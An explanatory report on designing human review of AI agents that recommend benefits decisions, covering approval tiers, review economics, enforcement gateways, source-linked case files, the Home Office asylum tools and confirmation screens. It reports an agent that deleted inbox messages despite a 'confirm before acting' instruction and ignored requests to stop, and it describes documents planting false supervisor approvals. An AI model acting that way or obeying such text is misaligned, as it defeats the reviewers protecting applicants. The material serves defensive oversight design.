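Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in real use. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and with the interface through which other companies use its models. Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

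Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users now oversee the agent by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

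The two trends fit that explanation but don't establish it. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users may approve each action because they haven't changed the settings. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The study doesn't measure how many errors they caught, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people letting its agents work longer.

Programmers can also run code, see it fail and undo the change, but the benefits office gets no such signal when it wrongly refuses a claim. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower or to take another form when checking an output requires as much expertise as producing it.

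The office can still apply part of the advice by letting the agent sort files and extract figures without approval, watching for unusual patterns, and keeping a way to stop the agent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it studied on its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Sending a refusal letter is one of these rare irreversible actions, so the office can require confirmation for it and still let the agent do most other things alone.

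### The tiers that platforms offer

Companies that sell tools for building agents have moved towards similar tiers. AWS suggests letting agents read data without approval and having one reviewer approve low-risk changes. It suggests stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, which can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. By that standard, the rent payment and the refusal letter both belong in the strictest tier.

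OpenAI's browser agent Operator also had three levels. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Singapore's IMDA framework lists triggers for human approval instead of setting levels: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set.

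Platforms also differ in what the person can do at a checkpoint. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers "user confirmation", which shows the person the action and its parameters to approve or reject. Its "return of control" option hands the proposed action back to the customer's application, which can change the parameters, run further checks or reject it. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets people approve, edit or reject a proposed action. The benefits office needs the edit option so that a reviewer who finds the back pay can correct the income to 1,750 euros instead of only rejecting the refusal.

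A label in the settings may not describe what the software does. When Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, it offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser log showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. OpenAI's Codex did better because automatic review was off by default and had a visible switch, though the switch covered every tool in the session. These products change quickly, so an office should test the version it buys.

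Tiers also need a limit on reviewers' workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes thresholds for how many reviews each person handles per tier and period. Without a limit, the office could keep adding steps to the "needs confirmation" tier until reviewers again have only nine seconds per review.

### When a review pays

Every review costs money, but it saves money only when it catches an error. If a recommendation is wrong with probability p and each uncaught error costs L, the office expects to lose p × L per case without review. With p = 0.05 and L = 400 euros, the expected loss is 20 euros per case.

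A review costs c, here 4 euros. Reviewers catch a share d of the wrong recommendations, so the office still loses p × (1 − d) × L on those they miss. They also change or reject a share f of the correct recommendations, which is the false rejection rate, and each of these mistakes costs k. The expected cost per case with review is therefore:

c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × k

The review pays if this is less than p × L. Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides gives the condition:

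p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × k

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. If the false rejection rate is 5% and each false rejection costs 20 euros, the right side is 4 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 = 4.95 euros. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the left side is 12 euros and the review is worth it. If they catch only 10%, the left side is 2 euros and the office would save money by not reviewing.

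| Per month, 10,000 cases | No review | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that go out | 500 | 200 | 450 |
| Loss from these errors | 200,000 euros | 80,000 euros | 180,000 euros |
| Cost of review | 0 euros | 40,000 euros | 40,000 euros |
| Cost of false rejections | 0 euros | 9,500 euros | 9,500 euros |
| Total | 200,000 euros | 129,500 euros | 229,500 euros |

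The break-even catch rate is 4.95 / 20, or about 25%, so an office needs to know its own catch rate to tell whether its review saves or wastes money.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a simpler formula, the standard cost-loss model, which assumes that reviewers catch every error. In this model, a review is worthwhile whenever the probability of an error exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. For the benefits office that threshold is 4 / 400, or 1%, so a 5% error rate would easily justify review under that assumption. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review and shows that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because errors in different fields cost different amounts. For example, an income needs more checking than a telephone number.

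*READY or Not* (2026) varied the assumed success rate of human review while keeping the evidence about the agents the same. The assumed rate, not the agents' ability, determined how much of the range of reliability targets could be met. So an office planning a new system may learn more from testing its reviewers than from comparing models.

A better agent can make reviewing every case uneconomic. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, catching every error would prevent a loss of only 4 euros per case, while the right side would be 4.99 euros. The office would then do better to concentrate on the cases where the recommendation is most likely to be wrong.

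This can be true even at today's error rate. Suppose the warning signs picked out 2,000 cases that contained 400 of the 500 errors. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors, reviewing these cases would prevent an average loss of 48 euros per case and cost 4.80. Reviewing the other 8,000 would prevent an average loss of 3 euros per case and cost about 5. On cost alone, the office should review only the 2,000.

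### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits rights and legal duties. The ten-second reviews would cost about 11 cents each. If they caught 20% of the errors and led to no false rejections, they would prevent a loss of 4 euros per case. By the formula, they would be well worth doing, even though they would very probably fail the legal tests. The warehouse worker also has the same claim to real consideration even though his case is among the 8,000 that look safe. The office can therefore use the formula to decide where to spend extra time, but not to decide which applicants get a human decision.

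The office should include the applicant's losses in L, as well as its own costs for appeals and corrections. Otherwise, L may be small even when a wrong refusal causes the applicant to miss rent. Some harms, such as losing a home, have no obvious monetary value.

The risk of rare disasters is even harder to estimate. Suppose one case in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe that costs 2 million euros, such as a leak that exposes someone to a violent former partner. That adds 20 euros to the expected loss per case, as much as all the ordinary errors together. But the office would see such a case about once every ten months, far too rarely to estimate the probability from its own data. It should forbid steps that could cause this kind of harm, or always have a person confirm them, without first calculating the expected loss.

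Errors can also spread from one step to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed actions do more harm when more of its earlier actions also went unreviewed. In its example, the expected harm from one action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. The lowest-cost policy would be to review nothing if errors didn't spread, but because they do, it is to review about a fifth of the actions. The numbers depend on the chosen parameters, but they are a reason to check early figures that much else depends on, such as the income.

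Finally, reviewers' time may be worth more than their wages. *Queue & AI* (2026) also counts the delay to other cases while someone checks the present one. When there is a backlog, a review that costs 4 euros in wages also delays rent payments for everyone further back in the queue, so the probability of error must be higher to justify the review.

### Enforcing the confirmation in software

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

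A language model processes an instruction of this kind as text, together with the rest of its input, including the user's request and the contents of documents. It usually follows the instruction, but nothing guarantees that it will. In a long task, the model may stop following it. An uploaded file may also contain a sentence claiming that a supervisor has already approved the case. Michael and Roesner therefore class systems that rely on the agent's best efforts as having no known enforcement mechanism.

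To enforce confirmation, the office has to control the only route to the action. Turan calls this "owning the chokepoint, not requesting cooperation", and concedes that the tool in the study still relies on cooperation, because it works only if someone configures the agent to ask. Stronger designs place a gateway between the agent and its tools, or run the agent in an environment with no access to the real files, network or payment system.

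The benefits office could build this in four steps:

1. It gives the agent an account that can read case documents and write drafts but cannot send letters or start payments.
2. When a draft is ready, a separate workflow program pauses the case and sends the draft to the reviewer.
3. The approval application checks who the reviewer is and stores her decision with the case number, the outcome and the exact amount.
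4. The letter and payment programs act only if they find a stored confirmation that matches what they are about to do.

In the last step, the payment request must match what the reviewer approved, because the agent might revise its draft after her approval. If she approved an award of 300 euros a month and the request is for 500, the payment program must refuse it.

AWS describes a ready-made way to pause a workflow for approval. Its Step Functions service issues a token and resumes the workflow only when the approval application returns the token with a result. The application holds the necessary credentials, so the agent should have no access to them. If nobody answers in time, AWS recommends passing the request to someone else or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. In benefits work, blocking can harm an applicant who needs the money for rent, so the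 office should send an overdue case to a second reviewer and treat a growing queue as a fault.

The software that sorts actions into classes needs the same care. Yan built a program in which a language model assigns tools to categories such as "delete" or "spend", so that a user's rules can apply to them. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Asking the user about uncertain classifications reduced this to 11% but raised the share of tools that the rules interrupted unnecessarily from 4% to 7%. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be the only security boundary. The benefits office has a much shorter list of actions, so its staff can classify each one by hand and write the result into ordinary code.

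The office should then try to break the arrangement before using it for real cases. Testers can ask the agent to pay without confirmation, change an amount after approval, or upload a document containing a false approval. They should also look for ways around the controls, such as an email account through which the agent could send a refusal without using the letter program. None of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey has a formal proof that its enforcement code works, so tests like these are the main evidence an office can get. They can show that no payment leaves without a reviewer's confirmation, but not that the reviewer opened the payslip before confirming.

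## Preparing a case file that can be checked

The benefits office can now block any payment that lacks a confirmation, but its reviewer still has only six minutes for each case. Finding all 20 values in the documents herself would take ten minutes at 30 seconds each, and she would be repeating the agent's work. If a link took her straight to the right line and she needed five seconds per value, she would finish in under two minutes, leaving four minutes for the rules and anything the agent may have missed.

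### Linking each value to its source

*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes how such links work in LEXI, a prototype for lawyers who examine a company's documents before a takeover. Text-recognition software turns each page into text and stores the position of every paragraph and table. A language model then answers a fixed set of questions about the document and copies out the passage behind each answer, with its page number. Ordinary code searches for that passage in the stored text and, if it finds a match, highlights the lines on the original page. If nothing is highlighted, the lawyer knows that the quotation may not be in the document.

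The search cannot catch text-recognition errors, because the model and the code both work from the recognised text. If the software misreads a rent of 640 euros as 460, the model copies 460 and the search finds a match. The link therefore has to open an image of the original page, where the reviewer can see the 640.

It is still hard to link an extracted value to the exact words it came from. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. General language models and coding agents such as Claude Code returned no source positions by default, so an office that uses one has to add them itself. The best system scored 84.9% for giving the right value with the right page, but only 46.4% for giving the right value and marking the right words. Both are F1 scores, which fall when a system returns something wrong or leaves something out. Zhang and colleagues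 work for the company that sells the best-scoring system, so a buyer should repeat the test on its own documents.

The links are probably more useful to a reviewer than the 46.4% suggests. A marked area counted as correct only if its overlap with the correct area was at least half of the total area covered by the two. A box around a whole line could fail that test even though a reviewer would spot the figure at once. However, a page number alone is not enough when a payslip shows a dozen amounts.

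A missing link to a source also suggests that a value may be wrong. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports that 49.0% of the values that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from a difficult set of receipts were correct. Values with a located source were correct about 35 percentage points more often than values without one. The benefits office could therefore list every value without a source as an open question.

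### Separating facts, inferences and the recommendation

In the warehouse worker's case, a single field called "monthly income" hid the agent's mistake of treating the payslip's total as regular income.

LEXI labels each answer as "exact" if the model copied it from the document, "inferred" if it needed a deduction or reformatting, and "not found" if the information is absent. With similar labels, and with separate fields for what the payslip states and what the rules count, a correct case file for the warehouse worker would contain these lines:

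| Item | Status | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pay for March | Quoted | 2,150 euros | Payslip |
| Back pay | Quoted | 400 euros | Payslip |
| Regular income | Inferred | 2,150 − 400 = 1,750 euros | Both payslip lines and the rule on regular income |
| Income limit | Quoted | 1,900 euros | The office's rules |
| Recommendation | Proposed | Award | Regular income is below the limit |

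An agent could still leave out the back pay and infer a regular income of 2,150 euros. But the reviewer would see an inference with no calculation and would know that matching the number to the payslip isn't enough to confirm it.

The case file should contain only the evidence that supports the recommendation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, distinguishes such evidence from material that only influenced the result. If the agent read an old letter about a dispute with the landlord before it drafted the refusal, the letter may have affected the wording without justifying the refusal. The letter belongs in the full trace, but listing it as a source would make the refusal look better founded than it is.

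The recommendation should name the rule it applies and the smallest change that would reverse the result. For the wrong refusal, the entry could read, "Refuse, because income of 2,150 euros exceeds the limit of 1,900 euros. The result would change if at least 250 euros of this income did not count." Ordinary code can calculate the 250 euros by subtraction. The reviewer then knows to check the payslip for income that should not count, and finds 400 euros of back pay, which is enough to reverse the result. Where a rule has several conditions, the code can change one at a time and list the changes that would reverse the result.

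When the reviewer corrects a fact, the software should apply the rule again instead of keeping the old recommendation. Similarly, LEXI drafts its final report only from findings that lawyers have reviewed, and its instructions forbid the model to reassess their risk ratings.

The case file also has to list what is missing and where the documents disagree. Suppose the application form gives a rent of 640 euros and the tenancy agreement gives 620. The agent should show both figures with their links, state which one it used and say whether the other would change the result. Some systems can resolve such conflicts without showing them. LEXI splits long documents into overlapping parts, then calls the model again to merge the answers and resolve contradictions between them. The lawyer gets a single answer and may never learn of a conflict unless the explanation mentions it.

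### Which errors a source link reveals

| Error | Example | Does the link reveal it? | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Rent of 640 euros read as 460 | Yes, if it opens the original page | Compare the figure with the form |
| Right value from the wrong document | Income taken from last year's payslip | Only if the reviewer notices the date | Compare dates and names with the claim |
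| Invented value | A date of birth where the form is blank | Usually, because no passage contains it | Search for the quoted passage |
| Omission | A partner's wages on a bank statement | No | Completeness list, totals, search of the original |
| Correct facts, wrong conclusion | Back pay counted as regular income | Not by itself | Rule, calculation and what would change the result |

A value from the wrong document is easy to miss because the link works and the number on the screen matches the number on the page. The date and the person's name should therefore appear beside the value. Zhang and colleagues describe a related error in which a system picks the wrong one of several similar dates or amounts in a long document.

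They also found that the typical failure on dense forms is inventing values for blank fields. A link to the source usually exposes this, but a model can link to a real passage that has nothing to do with the value. The code should check both that the passage exists and that it contains the value.

An office has to test its links separately from its answers. In LEXI's first evaluation, a human expert found that all 41 extracted answers matched the reference answers, but did not compare the quoted passages. Even for the answers, 41 successes are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, and Hübers and colleagues call the sample too small. They also cite an experiment on regulatory questions in which a model without source documents scored almost as high for answer quality as a system that retrieved them, although the model cited nothing and misstated legal obligations.

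### Finding what the agent left out

Each link starts from an extracted value, so it can't lead to a fact that the agent never extracted. A reviewer could open all 20 links, find every value correct and still miss the partner's wages.

AI systems are more likely to leave out records when a document is long. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. The systems that did badly on long documents mainly dropped whole records rather than misreading them. A list of bank transactions can therefore stop halfway through the year even though every line in it is correct.

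The simplest remedy is a completeness list, which the office draws up from its rules before seeing any of the agent's output. For rent assistance, the list might include every adult in the household, every source of income, the rent and the dates of the tenancy. The agent must fill in each item or enter "not found", because an empty field doesn't show whether the agent looked.

LEXI has such a list for each type of document, so a sorting error can lead to the wrong questions. If the software files a bank statement as a tenancy agreement, the list it uses won't include a question about incoming wages. In tests on two small collections of real documents, the best model's first choice of type was right 98.1% and 95.2% of the time. LEXI lets lawyers correct the type before extraction starts.

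Code can also check extracted numbers against printed totals. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) uses this check on fiscal tables, whose columns must add up to their totals, to detect a wrong or missing number and narrow down where it is. The same check works on payslips. If the agent had to extract every pay line, and it recorded regular pay of 1,750 euros and a total of 2,150, the remaining 400 euros would need an explanation.

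A second model can also look for missing data. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers instructed a model to compare extracted data with the original papers and quote any text that had been missed. The reviewer can then check each quotation through a link, like any other value. But Zhang and colleagues warn that systems from the same family share mistakes, so the second model should come from a different family than the first.

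All of these checks miss a fact if nobody thought to ask about it, it changes no total and both models overlooked it. The office therefore needs people to search the original documents. Reviewers could search every file for a few terms, such as "bonus" or "back pay", and staff could read a random sample of files in full before they see what the agent extracted.

### How field errors add up

The estimate that roughly 1,800 of the office's 10,000 monthly case files contain a wrong value assumes independent errors and 20 fields that are each right 99% of the time:

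1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.182

This share of about 18% changes quickly with the accuracy of each field:

| Accuracy per field | Files of 20 fields with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 74% | 99.8% |

To bring the share down to 5%, the agent would have to get each field right 99.74% of the time.

The bottom row is plausible. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that leading models fail on 26% of fields in DocILE, an invoice benchmark with 55 fields. An office that receives clean, familiar forms may do far better, but it should measure its own accuracy before assuming it is 99%.

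In practice errors are rarely independent, because one blurred scan can spoil several fields. The office would still have about 2,000 wrong fields a month, but they would be in fewer files. If each affected file had four errors, there would be only 500 such files, or 5% of the total. With 99% accuracy per field, the share of files with errors can range from 1%, if every field in the affected files is wrong, to 20%, if no file has more than one error.

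### Testing the model's confidence

Since most fields are right, one option is to flag only the doubtful ones for the reviewer. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) proposes a score for each document and each field, so a team can decide which files to review and where to look in them. The office reviews every file, so only the field scores would help it.

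Two common scores come from the model itself. One is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text as it wrote the value, and the other is a confidence level that the model writes in its output. Researchers often judge such scores by how often a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On DocILE, the text probabilities reached 0.705 and the written confidence level reached 0.692.

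*Beyond Logprobs* attributes these poor results to the fact that the scores measure the model's confidence in the text it produces, whereas many extraction errors come from unreadable scans or ambiguous layouts that the model can't detect. If text recognition has turned a rent of 640 into 460, the model may still give 460 a high score.

Stated confidence did better on the receipts mentioned earlier, reaching 0.845. The documents and models differed, so the benefits office cannot infer from either result what to expect from its own agent.

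The office has to compare the scores with outcomes. Suppose its staff check 2,000 fields by hand and find 20 errors. The model had assigned at least 99% confidence to 1,900 of the fields, including 14 of the wrong ones. Since 99.3% of those 1,900 fields were correct, its confidence would be well calibrated in this range, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Yet if the office flagged only the other 100 fields, a reviewer who took the absence of a flag as proof that a field was correct would miss 14 of the 20 errors.

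As *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) points out, even a calibrated probability is not yet a decision. It describes a way to set the threshold above which the software accepts a field without human review:

1. The office chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted fields.
2. It takes documents with known answers that it did not use to build the system.
3. It chooses a threshold at which a statistical test shows, with a set level of confidence, that the error rate among accepted fields stays within the limit.
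4. It sends every field below the threshold to a person.

Testing a threshold for accepting fields takes a lot of data. Suppose the office tolerates an error rate of 0.5% and wants to be 95% sure that one threshold, fixed in advance, meets it. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent fields would be 0.995^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 598. So the office needs about 600 accepted fields with no errors, and more if it finds an error or compares several thresholds.

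The result also holds only for documents like those in the test. If a large employer changes the layout of its payslips, the office should test again. The limit applies to the average error rate across all accepted fields, so the rate for income could be much higher. Income should therefore stay on the reviewer's list whatever its score.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses two tools to prepare material for its caseworkers. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises policy information about the countries people have fled. Neither recommends a decision, but both raise the problem of how to check their summaries.

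The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of both tools between May and December 2024. The summariser's pilot ran in two decision-making units over two eight-week phases. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

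Participants with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. The saving is a rough estimate because participants reported their own figures and the Home Office chose the units based on availability.

The summaries gave no references to the transcript, so a decision-maker had to search it to check a doubtful sentence. The designers had left the references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said this limited the time they saved.

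Technical specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The cases whose summaries were removed went ahead in the usual way. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. That is about six people if the figure comes from the survey after the first phase, which 26 people answered.

Removing the bad summaries protected the applicants, but it also meant that the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the errors. The Home Office found that a similar share of sampled decisions passed its quality check with and without the tool, but this result applies only to summaries that a specialist had already approved. The 23 minutes cover only the decision-makers' time and exclude the time specialists spent checking.

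The quality check may have been too weak to detect a difference anyway. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that 54% of decisions met the quality standard in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers also checked the work of the technical specialists who grade decisions, and rated only 38% of their assessments satisfactory. That share was even lower the year before, when the pilot took place.

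Policy Search saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, but they still had to open the full policy document. In the survey, 79% were confident that its answers were accurate and 5% were not.

Policy Search reached all decision-making units by July 2025. Norris (2026) said in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the summariser went live on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, when an MP asked about error rates, Norris had cited the 9% figure from the pilot.

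Later checks gave higher figures. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) reports that specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and that 22% failed. Of the 56 summaries that went to a second check, 30 failed, or about 15% of the whole sample. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, estimates that the sample covered 0.3% of the cases in that period. The Home Office has not published the number of summaries, but even if there were only 25,000, it checked less than 1% of them.

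The 22% and the pilot's 9% are not directly comparable, because the criteria differ. According to the department's reply to a freedom of information request, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if specialists consider it unhelpful as an overview of the case or score it low for consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not make it fail. An accurate summary that omits a threat to the applicant's life could therefore pass, unless the specialist also judged it unhelpful. A minister confirmed in August that testing of Policy Search had stopped.

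Three barristers commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group consider parts of this practice likely to be unlawful. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* (2026), they object that the summaries may leave out crucial facts and that no safeguard requires caseworkers to compare them with the original. Applicants aren't told that the department used AI and can't see or correct the summary, although they know best what they said. No court has ruled on the barristers' opinion.

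The Home Office replies that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers have no duty to verify the output against its source. Both statements can be true, because someone can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript has a good chance of noticing an important omission in the summary. But the pilot measured time saved on reviewing transcripts, and some of that time may have been saved by reading them less thoroughly. Caseworkers may also have saved time by using the summary to refresh their memory after a full reading, which would be harmless. The pilot did not separate the two.

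In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the asylum tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department has promised updated evaluations, and the borders inspectorate is considering an investigation. To find out whether caseworkers notice bad summaries, the department would have to show them some, which it could do safely with closed cases.

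## Designing the confirmation screen

The confirmation screen determines the order in which the reviewer sees the contents of the case file, which answers she can give, and how much work each answer takes. These choices affect whether she notices the warehouse worker's back pay within her six minutes.

### What comes first

The shortest possible screen would show "Refuse rent assistance?" above two buttons. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example of what such a prompt leaves out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the individual invoice rows, which the user wanted to withhold. The request doesn't show this because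 the problem arose several steps earlier, when the agent built the file.

The warehouse worker's refusal also comes from a mistake in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues put the user's original restriction word for word at the top of the screen, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. The benefits office can do the same with its rule: "Only regular monthly income counts. The limit is 1,900 euros."

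A list of the agent's steps would be a worse way to start the confirmation screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, they had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The most common error was estimating the youth price after failing to find it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed, although the agent's steps were on the screen.

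The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants said so 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The checklist also took the longest to use. The participants' explanations are more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

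The process looks reasonable in the warehouse worker's case too, but one of the assumptions is wrong. The screen could state it as "All 2,150 euros of March pay counted as regular income." That line should appear near the top, next to the rule the assumption may break, and the list of steps can go behind a link.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Once the reviewer has read "Refuse", she may look at the payslip mainly for evidence that supports refusal. The office could avoid this by hiding the recommendation until she has formed her own view.

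In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people on three ways to make users think before relying on an AI's advice: having them decide for themselves first, wait for the advice to appear, or request it. Participants followed wrong advice less often under these designs than when the software displayed the advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more than others.

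In a later study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-ray images with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the tool's answer were no slower, but they agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. In a benefits office, the same effect would raise the catch rate but also the false rejection rate.

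Neither experiment involved an agent that had worked through many steps and documents, so it is still uncertain how well the results apply to such agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention designs of this kind as something to test in future work on agents.

A reviewer with six minutes has time to answer the one question on which the result depends, but not to decide the whole claim from scratch. The screen could first show the payslip and the rule, with an empty field for the income that counts. If she enters 1,750 euros and the agent used 2,150, the software can show the difference before it shows the recommendation. The agent's figure must stay hidden until she has entered hers, because she might just accept 2,150 if it were already in the field.

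At 30 seconds per case, this would take about 83 of the office's 1,000 review hours a month. Doing it only for the 2,000 cases with warning signs would take about 17 hours. The office should also include a few randomly chosen cases without warning signs, since those signs miss some errors.

### Arranging the evidence

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the arrangement of evidence matters. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four screens. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests were harmless, and the other six would have broken the user's restrictions.

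The plain prompt contained only a short description of the action. The second screen added exact details such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but marked the earlier steps that mattered and showed their combined effect directly above the buttons. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer had to judge whether this was allowed.

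| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing people the facts at all. The rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points when the software linked the facts. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the second drop was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so the data are compatible with a large benefit from linking and with none. The evidence that linking saved time is somewhat stronger, though its interval only just excludes zero.

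Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they had not registered it in advance. Their participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and half of the requests the participants saw were unsafe. At the benefits office, only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, so its reviewers have less reason to be suspicious.

If the study's rates held for the office's 10,000 cases, moving from the plain prompt to linked consequences would lead reviewers to catch about 154 more of the 500 wrong recommendations, but also to reject about 554 more of the 9,500 correct ones. Most of the extra rejections would be mistaken because so few recommendations are wrong. With the earlier figures of 400 euros for an uncaught error and 20 euros for a false rejection, the office would avoid about 61,700 euros in losses and incur about 11,100 euros in costs. The change would be worthwhile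 at these figures, but not if each false rejection cost more than about 110 euros, for example because it delayed someone's rent for weeks.

Linking did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with the linked screen and the same number out of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short for such cases and that a step-by-step derivation might work better.

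The volunteers also saw only correct statements about consequences. In a separate test, the monitoring software that would have to produce these statements identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer who has learned to trust the statement above the buttons may stop checking the evidence below it, and the study can't show how often she would then miss an error. Hossain and colleagues want a further study using deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

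The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives a reason to worry about this. They built a new screen around the checklist from their second study and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged answers, half of them wrong, with this screen and with a copy of the existing one.

Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the old one, but the study had so few participants that the confidence interval includes no difference. Participants made 37 of 48 judgements correctly (77.1%) with the new screen and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the old one.

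Confidence increased more clearly. Participants who mistook a wrong answer for a right one rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed. The screen also showed check marks beside requirements that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete.

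The benefits office should therefore reserve check marks for things that ordinary code or a person has verified, and label the agent's own claims as claims. It also shouldn't choose a screen just because reviewers like it or feel sure of their decisions when using it, because designs with those qualities did not reliably help people find errors in these studies.

### Which answers to offer

A screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" works badly when the recommendation is nearly right or the evidence is incomplete. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the 12 participants wanted to propose an alternative when the agent stopped for approval. In their second study, participants could also answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers realised during the study that this was a valid answer for several tasks.

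The benefits office needs four answers:

- **Accept** carries out the action exactly as the screen shows it.
- **Change** lets the reviewer correct a fact, after which the software applies the rules again and shows her the new result.
- **Reject** discards the recommendation and passes the case to a member of staff who decides it from the documents.
- **Ask for more** pauses the case and requests a particular document or a second opinion.

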